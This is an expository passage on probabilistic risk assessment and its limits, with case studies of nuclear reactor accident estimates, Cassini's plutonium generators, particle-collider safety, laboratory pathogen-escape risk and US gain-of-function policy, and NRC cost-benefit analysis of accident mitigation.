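Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the NRC, had misgivings about the study, especially its summary. In 1977 the NRC set up a review group of seven people with widely differing views on nuclear safety, led by the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the study's method and wanted the NRC to use it more. But they could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and they believed the error bounds were, in general, "greatly understated".

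They blamed thin data, poor statistics and the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures. They also doubted that fires, earthquakes and human mistakes contributed as little to the risk as Rasmussen's team had concluded. And they thought that no tree can be mathematically complete, so an analyst can at most give good reasons to think that the missing branches are small.

Some of the errors probably made reactors look too dangerous. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, checking for air leaks with a candle, started a fire that burned the cables of many safety systems at once. Trees tend to miss common-cause failures like this one. But the trees also left out improvisation, which is how the operators kept the cores cool. The review group had no way to weigh one kind of error against the other.

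On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that Rasmussen's findings might be right but that no one could measure whether they were. Wider error bounds matter a good deal to someone who has to make a decision. With an error factor of five, a probability of one in 20,000 could be anywhere from one in 4,000 to one in 100,000. If the factor should have been fifty, the range is one in 400 to one in a million, and at one in 400 the 100 American reactors would have a core melt every four years on average. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give much confidence in a probability well below the limit set by experience.

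The NRC accepted the findings. In a statement its chairman sent to Congress in January (Hendrie, 1979), it withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the study's figure for overall risk as reliable. It still supported wider use of PRA and allowed its staff to use the estimates to compare designs or requirements.

Ten weeks later a core partly melted at Three Mile Island. The accident began when the plant's normal cooling was interrupted. A valve then stuck open, causing a small leak, and the accident became serious when operators cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had identified all three problems (transients, small leaks and human error) as important, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was paying them too little attention. The team had therefore used PRA to identify the right kind of accident, though nobody could vouch for its probability.

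The industry's defenders thought Lewis had been too hard on the study. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* compared his review with earlier ones by EPRI, the industry's research institute. It concluded that the study's average was most likely twelve times too high, and at worst less than four times too low. But it also found that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13, which largely supported Lewis on the point that mattered most to him.

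### Estimates and the record of core melts

Reactors have now run long enough for people to compare PRA estimates with experience. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years. Raju counts eight reactors in which a significant amount of fuel melted: two at Saint-Laurent in France, one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald in East Germany, and three at Fukushima. That is about one for every 1,900 reactor-years.

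Makers of new reactors give far lower figures. Areva estimated one damaged core in 1.4 million reactor-years for its European design, and Westinghouse estimated one in 2 million for its AP1000. Officials of India's state nuclear company gave one in 10 million for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam, and a former head of the country's Atomic Energy Commission called the chance of an accident "1-in-infinity". If the true rate everywhere had been one in 10 million, the expected number of core melts by 2012 would have been 0.0015. Raju calculates that the record rules out a rate that low with a confidence of 1 − 4 × 10⁻²⁴.

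In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, NRC staff (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) answered critics who had made similar comparisons after Fukushima. They collected recent PRA results for 61 American reactors, which average about one in 20,000. They argued that dividing the world's accidents by its reactor-years treats all reactors as interchangeable. Chernobyl had a design that no American utility uses, and even among American plants the estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. Owners have also modified their plants since the accidents, often in response to them.

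It is hard to tell how much difference such changes have made. Rose and Sweeting estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years from the historical record, and found that the industry had learned little or nothing from past accidents, depending on which database they used. They had to rely on accident lists compiled by a newspaper and an academic because the International Atomic Energy Agency does not publish one.

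| Basis of the figure | One core-damage accident or melt per |
|---|---|
| World record, Fukushima as three accidents (Raju) | 1,900 reactor-years |
| World record, Fukushima as one accident (Raju) | 2,500 reactor-years |
| World record, separate analysis (Rose and Sweeting) | 3,704 reactor-years |
| US record, one accident (Siu and colleagues) | 3,840 reactor-years |
| PRA for US reactors in 1975 (NRC) | 20,000 reactor-years |
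| Recent PRAs for US reactors (Siu and colleagues) | 10,000 to 250,000 reactor-years |
| Makers' PRAs for new designs (Raju) | 1.4 million to 10 million reactor-years |

The American record does not contradict the American PRAs. At one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one accident in 3,840 reactor-years is about 17 percent, so Three Mile Island was only somewhat unlucky. The same rate fits the worldwide record badly. It implies 0.76 expected melts by 2012 and a chance of about one in 7,000 of six or more, six being the number that occurred if Fukushima is counted once. Either reactors elsewhere were more dangerous than American ones, which is plausible for Chernobyl, or the PRAs underestimate the risk, or both.

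Raju's case against the makers' figures is weaker than his 4 parts in 10²⁴ implies. He uses accidents that all happened in older reactors to judge designs with almost no operating history, though he still finds the figures hard to believe when he assumes that safety improves exponentially over time. His simplest calculation also treats the three Fukushima meltdowns as independent, although one tsunami caused them all. He warns against the same mistake in PRA. He acknowledges that the exact number depends on his model, and shows that the accident rate is still far above the makers' claims when Fukushima is counted as one accident.

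The comparison favours the PRAs in one respect, because they usually estimate core damage, which can occur before any fuel melts, whereas Raju counts only accidents with substantial melting. Counting all core damage would raise the observed rate. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* later counted ten core-damage events in 19,000 reactor-years, even with Fukushima counted as one, though it argues that the actual risk is significantly lower than this rate suggests.

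Operators will not have enough experience to settle the argument about new reactor designs for a very long time. To show with 95 percent confidence that a reactor type suffers core damage less than once in 2 million reactor-years, they would need about 6 million reactor-years without core damage. The world fleet accumulates about 450 reactor-years a year, so this would take about 13,000 years even if every reactor were of that type.

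The published uncertainty ranges capture only part of the uncertainty. Siu and colleagues found that in PRAs from the 1980s, the top of the range was typically at least about ten times the bottom. These ranges mostly cover doubt about the inputs, such as how often a pump fails. They leave out doubt about the model itself and accidents outside its scope, such as sabotage. In its 1990 study of five plants, the NRC advised caution about any core-damage frequency below one in 100,000, because of what PRAs might be missing. The estimates that Siu and colleagues report for new reactors are all below that level, ranging from one in 500,000 to one in 25 million.

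An assessor can still use probabilistic risk assessment to find a plant's weak points and compare possible repairs, since errors shared by two calculations partly cancel out in the comparison. A very low probability estimate is much less useful for deciding whether a plant is safe enough. Nourbakhsh's *Dealing with Beyond-Design-Basis Accidents in Nuclear Safety Decisions* suggests that regulators should rely on defence in depth where both the stakes and the uncertainty are high. This means using several different barriers so that safety does not depend on any one calculation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did this after Fukushima when it required extra measures against extreme external events.

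### Plutonium on a spacecraft

NASA used a similar analysis in its impact statements for Cassini, a spacecraft it sent to Saturn in October 1997. Cassini carried three generators that made electricity from the heat of decaying plutonium dioxide. NASA issued the EIS in July 1995 and then decided to go ahead with preparations (Federal Register, 1997). Four months before launch, NASA (1997) published a supplement based on updated safety analyses.

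The analysts listed accidents that could happen during launch or the cruise, including a plunge into the atmosphere when Cassini flew back past Earth to gain speed. For each accident, they estimated how likely it was, how likely it was to release plutonium, and how much it would release. They then calculated the expected harm. In an appendix to the EIS that NASA (2023) keeps online, the agency describes measuring the harm as extra deaths from cancer and as the area of land contaminated above a screening level of 7,400 becquerels per square metre (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second).

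In *A Scientific Critique of the Accident Risks from the Cassini Space Mission*, the physicist Michio Kaku goes through the 1995 statement line by line. He reports that NASA expected 2,300 cancer deaths over fifty years from the worst accident it considered credible. He argues that the agency consistently underestimated the risks and that the true toll could be many times higher.

NASA's method may also have overestimated the number of deaths. Most people in such a calculation receive a tiny dose, and analysts estimate deaths by scaling down the known effects of large doses. An added cancer risk of one in two million for each of five billion people comes to 2,500 deaths. *Explaining The Risks of The Cassini Mission* points out that some scientists think the body repairs the damage from very small doses, in which case the real number would be lower. It also warns that when analysts call a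 risk "low", they mean that its expected harm is low, so a very bad accident can still count as a low risk.

Cassini flew past Earth safely in August 1999, but one safe flight provides almost no evidence about whose probability estimate was right, and no evidence about the estimate of cancer deaths.

### The chance that the analysis is wrong

The ranges around a PRA estimate describe what follows if the tree is right. They do not include the chance that the whole argument is unsound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that for very small probabilities this omission can matter more than anything in the calculation. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

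P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and it is normally the only term an expert publishes. P(not A) is the probability that the argument is flawed, and P(X|not A) is the probability of the catastrophe if it is flawed.

Ord and colleagues describe three kinds of flaw: a mistaken theory, a bad model of the problem, and an error in the calculation. Competent people make all three kinds of mistake. In 1954 American weapons scientists expected a bomb test at Bikini Atoll to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute almost nothing. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program supplied figures in pounds of force that another read as newtons.

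The Reactor Safety Study's worst accident, with a published probability of one in a billion per reactor-year, can serve as an example. Suppose there is only one chance in a thousand that the analysis behind it is unsound, which seems generous after the Lewis review. Suppose also that if it is unsound, the accident has a probability of one in 100,000. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.00001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000000011

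The total probability is about one in 91 million, eleven times the published figure, and more than 90 percent of it comes from the possibility of error. Even if the team had refined its trees until they gave one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in 100 million.

Nobody knows P(X|not A). The one in 100,000 above is a guess, and a pessimist could get almost any answer by choosing a larger number. The formula does not imply that a flawed safety argument makes an activity dangerous. If a proof that a new toaster cannot destroy the Earth contains a mistake, there is still overwhelming evidence that it cannot. P(X|not A) has to be estimated from the evidence that remains without the argument, and for a new technology there may not be much.

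### Particle colliders

Ord and colleagues tested their idea on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva. Some people had feared that colliders might destroy the planet, for instance by creating a small black hole that grew or a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

The physicist Robert Jaffe and three colleagues reviewed such scenarios in 1999 for an earlier collider at Brookhaven. They argued from theory that the disasters were essentially impossible. They also cited cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. A separate group of physicists used similar evidence to put the chance of disaster below one in 50 million.

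In a 2004 paper, another physicist, Adrian Kent, objected that such a limit was not very reassuring. With six billion people alive, a chance of one in 50 million allows up to 120 expected deaths. The most cautious limit from Jaffe's group allowed 60,000. Kent accepted that Jaffe's group relied mainly on theory and not on these limits, but he thought other people had been too quick to treat the limits alone as sufficient. He was asking how small a probability has to be when everyone is at risk. The judge Richard Posner answered that question in monetary terms.

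CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, argued in a new safety review in 2008 that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about a million LHC experiments on Earth. This argument had a gap, because anything a cosmic ray creates moves so fast that it would probably pass straight through the Earth, while a collider could create something slow enough to stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast black holes. If such black holes were dangerous, these stars should not have lasted as long as they have. The stars are also better evidence than the Earth's own survival, since nobody would be here to observe the outcome if the Earth had been destroyed.

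Physicists have published no probability for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but Mangano put it at less than one in 10⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. Such a number can only be P(X|A), the probability of a disaster if every step of the argument is right. The theory may well give that figure, but no group of people can be that sure of having made no mistake. The same article quotes the particle physicist Lisa Randall, who wrote in another context that a prediction of low risk is "meaningless" if the uncertainty in its assumptions is much greater than the predicted risk.

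The strongest reply to this criticism is that the safety case has several parts, and all of them would have to be wrong for the LHC to be dangerous. Under most theories, the LHC cannot make black holes. If it did make them, they should evaporate almost at once. If they did not evaporate, the survival of old stars suggests that they would be harmless. If each of these three arguments has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a billion. The evidence from stars matters most because it comes from observation, so it still has some value if the theory of black holes is wrong.

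However, arguments can also have common-cause failures. The same small community of physicists made and checked all three arguments, which rely on some of the same theory. If one error in ten came from a shared assumption that undermined all three, the chance of all three failing would be about one in 10,000 instead of one in a billion. Even then a disaster would be very unlikely, because most errors about black holes would not lead to the Earth's destruction. But how unlikely is a matter of judgment, and a figure of one in 10⁴⁰ is no help in making that judgment.

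## Estimating the harm from an escaped pathogen

A damaged reactor can release no more radioactive material than it contains, but a pathogen multiplies, and one infected laboratory worker could in principle start a pandemic. An assessment of a laboratory therefore has to estimate how far a disease would spread as well as how often it would escape. For one laboratory over one year, the calculation is

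expected deaths = P(infection) × P(spread | infection) × number infected × share who die

P(infection) is the chance that someone catches the pathogen because of the laboratory's work. P(spread | infection) is the chance that this first case starts a self-sustaining outbreak.

Only the first term has much data behind it. American laboratories sent the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) 639 reports of released pathogens or toxins between 2004 and 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, a simulation study. Eleven of the reports concerned infected workers, none of whom died or infected anyone else. Eleven cases without onward spread are still compatible with a true transmission rate of up to 24 percent.

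Whether an outbreak sustains itself depends on the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each case infects. If R is below 1, the outbreak dies out after an average of 1/(1 − R) cases, which is two cases at R = 0.5 and ten at R = 0.9. If R is above 1, the outbreak may still die out by chance, but otherwise it grows until immunity or public health measures stop it. In the simplest model, with nobody immune and no countermeasures, a disease with R = 1.5 eventually infects 58 percent of the population. A modest error in R can therefore change the estimate from ten cases to several billion. An error in the accident rate can't change the estimate that much, so the later steps usually contribute most to both the total and its uncertainty.

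### The Boston laboratory

In 2003 Boston University won a grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to cover part of the cost of building the National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratories in the middle of the city. The building includes space at biosafety level 4, the highest level, for exotic pathogens that cause life-threatening disease. In its environmental impact statement, NIH modelled a complete failure of the level 4 containment and found the risk to the community negligible. Residents sued, and the Massachusetts courts overturned the state's approval. A federal judge asked NIH for more analysis.

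The National Research Council, an arm of the National Academies, reviewed NIH's first attempt in *Technical Input on the National Institutes of Health's Draft Supplementary Risk Assessments* (2007) and objected that the chosen pathogens did not represent a worst case. It wanted NIH to include agents that spread readily between people, and to show that its model responded properly to population density. The choice of pathogens was a serious fault, because if a disease hardly spreads, most of the values in the chain are close to zero from the start.

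NIH started again in 2008 with a panel of 16 outside experts. Its *Final Supplementary Risk Assessment* (2012) runs to 2,717 pages and includes a reader's guide. The analysts studied 13 pathogens, among them the 1918 influenza virus and the SARS coronavirus. They had enough data to calculate risks for only four and described the other nine qualitatively. They considered about 300 events that might breach containment and chose four kinds for detailed study: a needlestick, a centrifuge leak, an earthquake and transport accidents. To be cautious, they assumed that nobody noticed or reported the needlestick and that protective equipment did not reduce the risk.

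Some of NIH's other choices were less cautious. It calls the small quantities kept in the building "a key point in determining risk". That is true of anthrax, which barely spreads between people, so the amount released limits the number of victims. Influenza does spread between people, so the amount released affects only the chance of a first infection. NIH also followed federal guidance that does not require analysts to study events that happen less than once in 10 million years. An event just below that limit that killed 100 million people would still cause almost ten expected deaths a year.

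The lawsuits had concentrated on the level 4 laboratory, where scientists handle Ebola. But 1918 influenza, probably the most likely of the 13 pathogens to cause a pandemic, requires only level 3. The levels mainly reflect the danger to the person exposed rather than the danger to the world.

In the Federal Register's *Supplemental Record of Decision* (2013), NIH reported no statistically significant difference in public risk among sites in Boston, suburban Massachusetts and a small New Hampshire town. This is plausible for a disease that spreads easily, because an epidemic that took hold in New Hampshire would soon reach Boston. The number of people nearby should matter more if the disease hardly spreads. The estimates may also have been too uncertain to reveal a real difference.

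The National Research Council (NRC) kept reviewing the work as it went on. Boston University's *NRC Finds Flaws in Draft of NEIDL Risks* describes an objection to using expert opinion in place of missing data on the 13 pathogens. The final study still relied on expert estimates where the literature had none, which is hard to avoid with rare diseases. In the NRC's *Continuing Assistance to the National Institutes of Health*, reviewers called a near-final draft a substantial improvement. NIH concluded that the risk of infection or death ranged from very low to only remotely possible, and that researchers in the building faced the greatest share of it. NIH reaffirmed the funding in a decision that compares three sites but does not weigh the value of the research against the risk.

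### Livermore and Kansas

The laboratory at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, near San Francisco, got much less study. Tri-Valley CAREs, a local group that monitors the site, had sued over the first EA. After the Ninth Circuit's 2006 ruling on terrorism, the Department of Energy published a second EA in 2008 that considered an attack on the building and the theft of pathogens by outsiders or staff. It again found no significant impact. The group sued again, and in 2012 the same court upheld the department's work.

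The department therefore never had to write a full EIS, and an EA needs only a brief discussion of alternatives. Livermore's laboratory is smaller than Boston's and has no level 4 space, but that only partly explains why Livermore's review was an EA and Boston's ran to 2,717 pages. Opponents of Boston's laboratory could also sue under a state law, and a federal judge wanted more analysis.

An agency's estimate of the chance of an escape can change greatly when the agency repeats its assessment, as happened with the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility in Kansas. The facility's main pathogen, foot-and-mouth disease virus, threatens livestock and hardly ever infects people, so the case is relevant here only for its method. The Department of Homeland Security's 2010 assessment implied a chance of about 70 percent that the virus would escape and infect animals within 50 years. Its revised assessment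 in 2012 put the chance at about 0.1 percent.

The Research Council's reviewers acknowledged that designers had improved the building in the meantime, but thought the new figure depended on overly optimistic rates of human error that the department had not supported with evidence. Better filters and thicker walls don't stop a worker from carrying the virus out by mistake. An earlier EIS had compared Kansas with other sites, including the existing laboratory on Plum Island, off Long Island. In a separate report, the Research Council also compared the new facility with a smaller version and with keeping the Plum Island laboratory.

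### Two estimates that differ by a factor of 40 million

The most heated argument about such numbers concerns gain-of-function research, a loose term for experiments that give a pathogen new abilities. In 2012 two teams, one led by Ron Fouchier of Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, reported making H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more virulent or transmissible in mammals.

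In December 2014, Lipsitch and Inglesby published a sample calculation in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* to show how a risk assessment could work. They took the accident rate from the CDC reports, which recorded four infections at biosafety level 3 in 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2 percent per laboratory-year. They took the chance that one infection would spread widely, 5 to 60 percent, from published models. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.

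Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that an escaped influenza virus would infect 24 to 38 percent of the world's roughly 7 billion people, as past pandemics had infected that share of the population. They also assumed that between 1 and 60 percent of those infected would die, the upper figure being close to the death rate among people known to have caught H5N1. They estimated between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths for each year that one laboratory did such work. Using a second set of records, from the laboratories of an NIH institute, they estimated between 10,000 and more than 10 million expected deaths for each year of full-time work by one person.

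They estimated that the pandemic itself would kill 2 million to 1.4 billion people, but the lower figure looks like a misprint. Their own inputs give about 17 million (0.24 × 7 billion × 0.01), and only a number close to that produces 2,000 expected deaths. Rozell (2015), in *Assessing and managing the risks of potential pandemic pathogen research*, repeated the 2 million figure, and *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, then quoted Rozell.

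The highest estimate of harm is about 700 times the lowest. The accident rate is fixed at 0.2 percent, so the difference comes from the other inputs. The chance of spread varies 12-fold, the share of people infected 1.6-fold, and the share of infected people who die 60-fold.

Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, replied that these were averages that ignored the precautions in his own laboratory. He used the same CDC reports but noted that none of the infections involved a virus, so he put the rate below one in 70,000 per worker per year. He then lowered it again for each precaution. The reductions below are for a laboratory with ten workers.

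| Reason for the reduction | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only viral infections, per worker | 14 | Accident reports |
| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccinating staff | 3 | About 65 percent efficacy in the general population |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | About 80 percent efficacy |
| Vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | 100 | Assumption |
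| Quarantine | 100 | At most one contact instead of about 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | Assumption |

Together they make a pandemic about 40 million times less likely. Fouchier concluded that his laboratory would have less than one infection per million years, and that an infection would spread to others less than once in 33 billion years, which is about seven times the age of the Earth. He also thought Lipsitch and Inglesby's death rates were unrealistic, but this hardly matters at his probabilities, because even a pandemic that killed 1.4 billion people would add 0.04 expected deaths a year.

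Most of the range within Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate comes from the later steps, while the gap between the two sides comes from the earlier ones. The two sides differ by a factor of about 2,000 on the chance of infection and 20,000 on the chance that it spreads.

In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby examined Fouchier's reductions. Seeing no infections in 70,000 worker-years does not show that the rate is below one in 70,000, since by the usual statistical rule it could be three times that. Fouchier's total also included people who worked at other biosafety levels or with bacteria. Infections had in any case occurred in or from high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, Taiwan, Russia and the United Kingdom. They added that the 0.2 percent rate already reflects vaccines and drugs at many laboratories, so he had counted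 some of the protection twice.

Their best objection is that one accident can defeat several precautions at once. In three recent incidents, CDC staff moved dangerous material out of a high-containment laboratory because they thought it was harmless or did not know it was contaminated, so the people who received it had no reason to take antiviral drugs or go into quarantine. Similarly, one flood can disable all of a reactor's generators.

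Rozell cites an estimate that 5 to 15 percent of escapes would go undetected. If 5 percent do, and treatment and quarantine do nothing in those cases, Fouchier's two factors of 100 together reduce the chance of spread only about 20-fold, instead of 10,000-fold. Vaccination would still help a little. Lipsitch and Inglesby thought that even in a worker who got both the vaccine and the drugs promptly, infectiousness would fall by a factor of 5 to 8, not 100.

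Fouchier is right that a laboratory with sealed cabinets should be safer than average, though nobody knows by how much, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that an assessment should allow for this. But the figure of 33 billion years is no more believable than one in 10⁴⁰ was for the particle collider, because in both cases the chance of a mistake in the argument is far greater than the calculated risk.

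Other estimates fall in between. *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape* (Klotz, 2015) puts the chance of an escape that leads to a pandemic at 3 in 100,000, and says such a pandemic could kill 140 million people. In *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time"* (2015), Fouchier objected that Klotz had not justified any adjustment for the safety measures in place. The objection was fair, though Fouchier had little data for his own adjustments either.

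### Benefits and safer alternatives

Fouchier based his last reduction on the argument that viruses adapted to ferrets probably spread less well in people. But the experiments were mainly meant to identify which bird flu viruses might start a human pandemic, so if ferrets are a poor guide to humans, the work is less useful as well as less dangerous. The evidence on lethality was also limited. None of the six ferrets that caught the virus through the air died, but Lipsitch and Inglesby point out that this result is consistent with a true death rate as high as 46 percent.

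Fouchier also argued that nature is the greater threat, since influenza pandemics have occurred about every 30 years. This comparison matters only if the research makes natural pandemics less likely or less deadly. If natural and laboratory pandemics are equally severe, then at Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, one laboratory would have to prevent 0.3 to 3 percent of the expected deaths from natural influenza pandemics each year to offset the risk it adds. That seems difficult for one laboratory to achieve, though at Fouchier's rates almost any benefit would be enough.

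Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted a stricter comparison that counted only the benefits these experiments would add beyond those of the other influenza research the same money would fund. They acknowledged that the experiments might have unforeseen benefits, but so might the research that replaced them. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, derived a similar test from the Nuremberg Code, the post-war rules on human experiments. Under that test, scientists may put lives at risk only if the benefits are large enough and there is no safer way to obtain them.

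### The Gryphon study

During the funding pause, NIH hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits independently. Gryphon's analysts thought the data on human error were too poor to predict how often accidents would happen, so their 2016 study mostly compared modified viruses with natural strains to estimate how much each change would add to the risk. This avoids part of the dispute between Fouchier and his critics, because the unknown error rate affects both sides of the comparison, but it can't show whether the absolute risk is acceptable.

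The study did contain some absolute figures. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites Gryphon's estimates of a 0.002 to 0.1 percent chance each year that an accident in this kind of research in the United States would cause a pandemic, and of 4 million to 80 million deaths if a natural influenza strain escaped from a laboratory. Multiplying the two ranges gives 80 to 80,000 expected deaths a year from such accidents in U.S. research, although a modified virus could be worse than a natural one. Gryphon judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious a risk as accidents, so including it would roughly double the total.

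Gryphon also examined benefits and alternative methods, but only qualitatively, so readers could not subtract the risks from the benefits. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, the expert panel that managed the government's review, used the study in its recommendations and concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function work was risky enough to need extra oversight. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, two of Gryphon's analysts, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), later called for basic research on laboratory safety. Such research seems a better use of money than another calculation based on the same few infections.

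### US policy since 2025

The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review. A broader policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. His order also suspended federal funding for experiments that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research. The White House missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the drafts, told Reason (2025) there was no practical reason for the delay.

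The successor, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026), appeared in July 2026 and bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. This means work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as a more harmful or more transmissible agent, and that could seriously damage society. According to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, while this one considers the possible consequences. Considering consequences is better because a list can't include viruses that nobody has made yet.

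Research that might produce one of these outcomes needs an independent review before it can get federal money. The scientist and a committee at the scientist's institution write a risk-benefit assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous. A single national body then reviews both, ideally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation to the funding agency. The policy does not prescribe a method for the assessment or require any probabilities. The 2017 guidance required a comparison with safer ways to answer the same question, but this policy does not expressly require one.

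Scientists also do the first screening of their own proposals. The national body may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which they report that nothing needs review, and a scientist or institution that files a false report can lose up to five years of federal life-science funding. But the definition of "potential" excludes results that experts consider technically possible but "highly unlikely". An experiment with a one in 1,000 chance of producing a pandemic virus might therefore never reach the reviewers, regardless of how many people the virus could kill.

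The ban applies only to federal funding, and according to the policy, stopping private research would take new legislation. Purely computational work, including using AI to design new agents, stays legal unless it involves a foreign country or institution of concern. Agencies have until October 18, 2026 to set up the national review body and until November 17 to issue guidance to institutions. The 2025 order's suspension of funding remains in force until both are in place.

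## Comparing alternatives: the case of reactor accidents

Since 1989, reactor licensing has included a comparison with safer alternatives, which the 2026 policy on virus research does not expressly require. In a reactor's EIS, analysts consider changes that would make a severe accident (one that badly damages the core) less likely or less harmful. They estimate the dollar value of each change and subtract its cost.

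### From *Limerick* to a list of changes

The practice comes from a lawsuit over the Limerick Generating Station, a nuclear plant outside Philadelphia. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had refused to consider design changes that might reduce the harm from a severe accident there. It relied on a policy statement in which it had concluded that existing plants posed no undue risk. In *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC* (1989), the Third Circuit ruled that a policy statement could not replace the careful study that NEPA requires. The court also thought that a single answer was unlikely to suit all plants, because the effect of a change depends on a plant's design, construction and location, and a filter that traps radioactive gas, for example, does more good near Philadelphia than in a desert.

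The NRC's *National Environmental Policy Act Cost-Benefit Analysis Guidance* describes the method that followed, the analysis of severe accident mitigation alternatives. Analysts start with the plant's PRA to see which failures contribute most to the risk, and they estimate the harm a release would do outside the plant. Then they list possible changes to equipment, procedures and training, using ideas from the PRA, standard industry lists for each type of reactor, similar plants and sometimes the public. A plant might consider a watertight door for its generator room, a portable pump, or a written procedure for drawing cooling water from a second tank.

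Analysts first drop changes that do not suit the design, that the owner has already made, or that obviously cost too much or achieve too little. For each of the others they calculate:

net value = averted public dose + averted offsite property damage + averted dose to workers + averted onsite costs − cost of the change

All terms are in present-value dollars, and the onsite costs include cleanup, decontamination and replacement electricity. In this first calculation, analysts assume that the change would eliminate all risk of a severe accident. If the net value is still negative, they drop the change. If it is positive, they recalculate the benefit using only the accidents the change would affect. The NRC also recommends testing other assumptions, such as the speed of evacuation and the discount rate.

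The first calculation favors the changes because it assumes they would eliminate all the risk and because its rough cost estimates leave out maintenance and lost electricity sales while workers install the equipment. The method covers only reactors, and the NRC has no comparable analysis for plants that make nuclear fuel or for stores of nuclear waste.

### The price of a dose

The public-dose term has four parts:

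averted public dose = change in accident frequency × population dose × dollars per person-rem × present-value factor

A rem is a unit of radiation dose. One person-rem is one rem received by one person, or a tenth of a rem received by each of ten people. The population dose is the total dose to everyone the release would reach. The present-value factor converts a benefit that recurs every year into a single sum today, giving less weight to later years.

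The NRC recounted the history of the dollar figure when it revised the figure in 2022. The figure dates back to a 1974 hearing on the small releases that reactors make in normal operation. Published values ranged from $10 to $980 per person-rem. The commissioners found no consensus and remarked that the choice involved "aesthetic, moral, and human values". In 1975 they adopted an interim value of $1,000, which was above the published range, and it remained in use for twenty years.

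In 1995 the NRC replaced it with a calculation. It multiplied the value of a statistical life, the sum people will together pay for small risk reductions that add up to one expected death avoided, by the chance that one rem causes serious harm to health:

$3,000,000 × 0.00073 = $2,190

Staff rounded this to the nearest thousand, so the NRC used $2,000 and lost 9 percent of the value to rounding. The 2022 revision tripled the value of a statistical life and used a lower risk figure, from the Environmental Protection Agency, that counts only fatal cancers:

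$9,000,000 × 0.00058 = $5,220

The NRC now rounds to two significant figures, which gives $5,200 in 2014 dollars. Inflation accounts for part of the increase since 1995, and it has also raised the cost of pumps and engineers. The new figure leaves out nonfatal cancers, for which the staff were preparing separate guidance.

### A worked case

A hypothetical reactor has a one in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that would expose the surrounding population to 2 million person-rem. At the NRC's risk figure, that dose would cause about 1,160 cancer deaths. The owner wants to run the plant for another 20 years, and analysts discount future benefits at 7 percent a year.

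A change that eliminated this accident would avert an average of 20 person-rem a year (0.00001 × 2,000,000), worth $104,000 at $5,200 each. With a discount rate r and a period of t years, the present-value factor is (1 − e^(−rt))/r, which comes to 10.76 here. So the benefit is:

0.00001 × 2,000,000 × $5,200 × 10.76 ≈ $1.1 million

Preventing an accident that would kill more than a thousand people is therefore worth only $1.1 million. The arithmetic is right, because the expected number of deaths over 20 years is only 0.23, but it shows why costly changes rarely pass. Public dose alone would justify a $10 million filter only if the accident had a probability of about one in 11,000 a year and the filter stopped the entire dose. At the old price of $2,000, the benefit would have been about $430,000.

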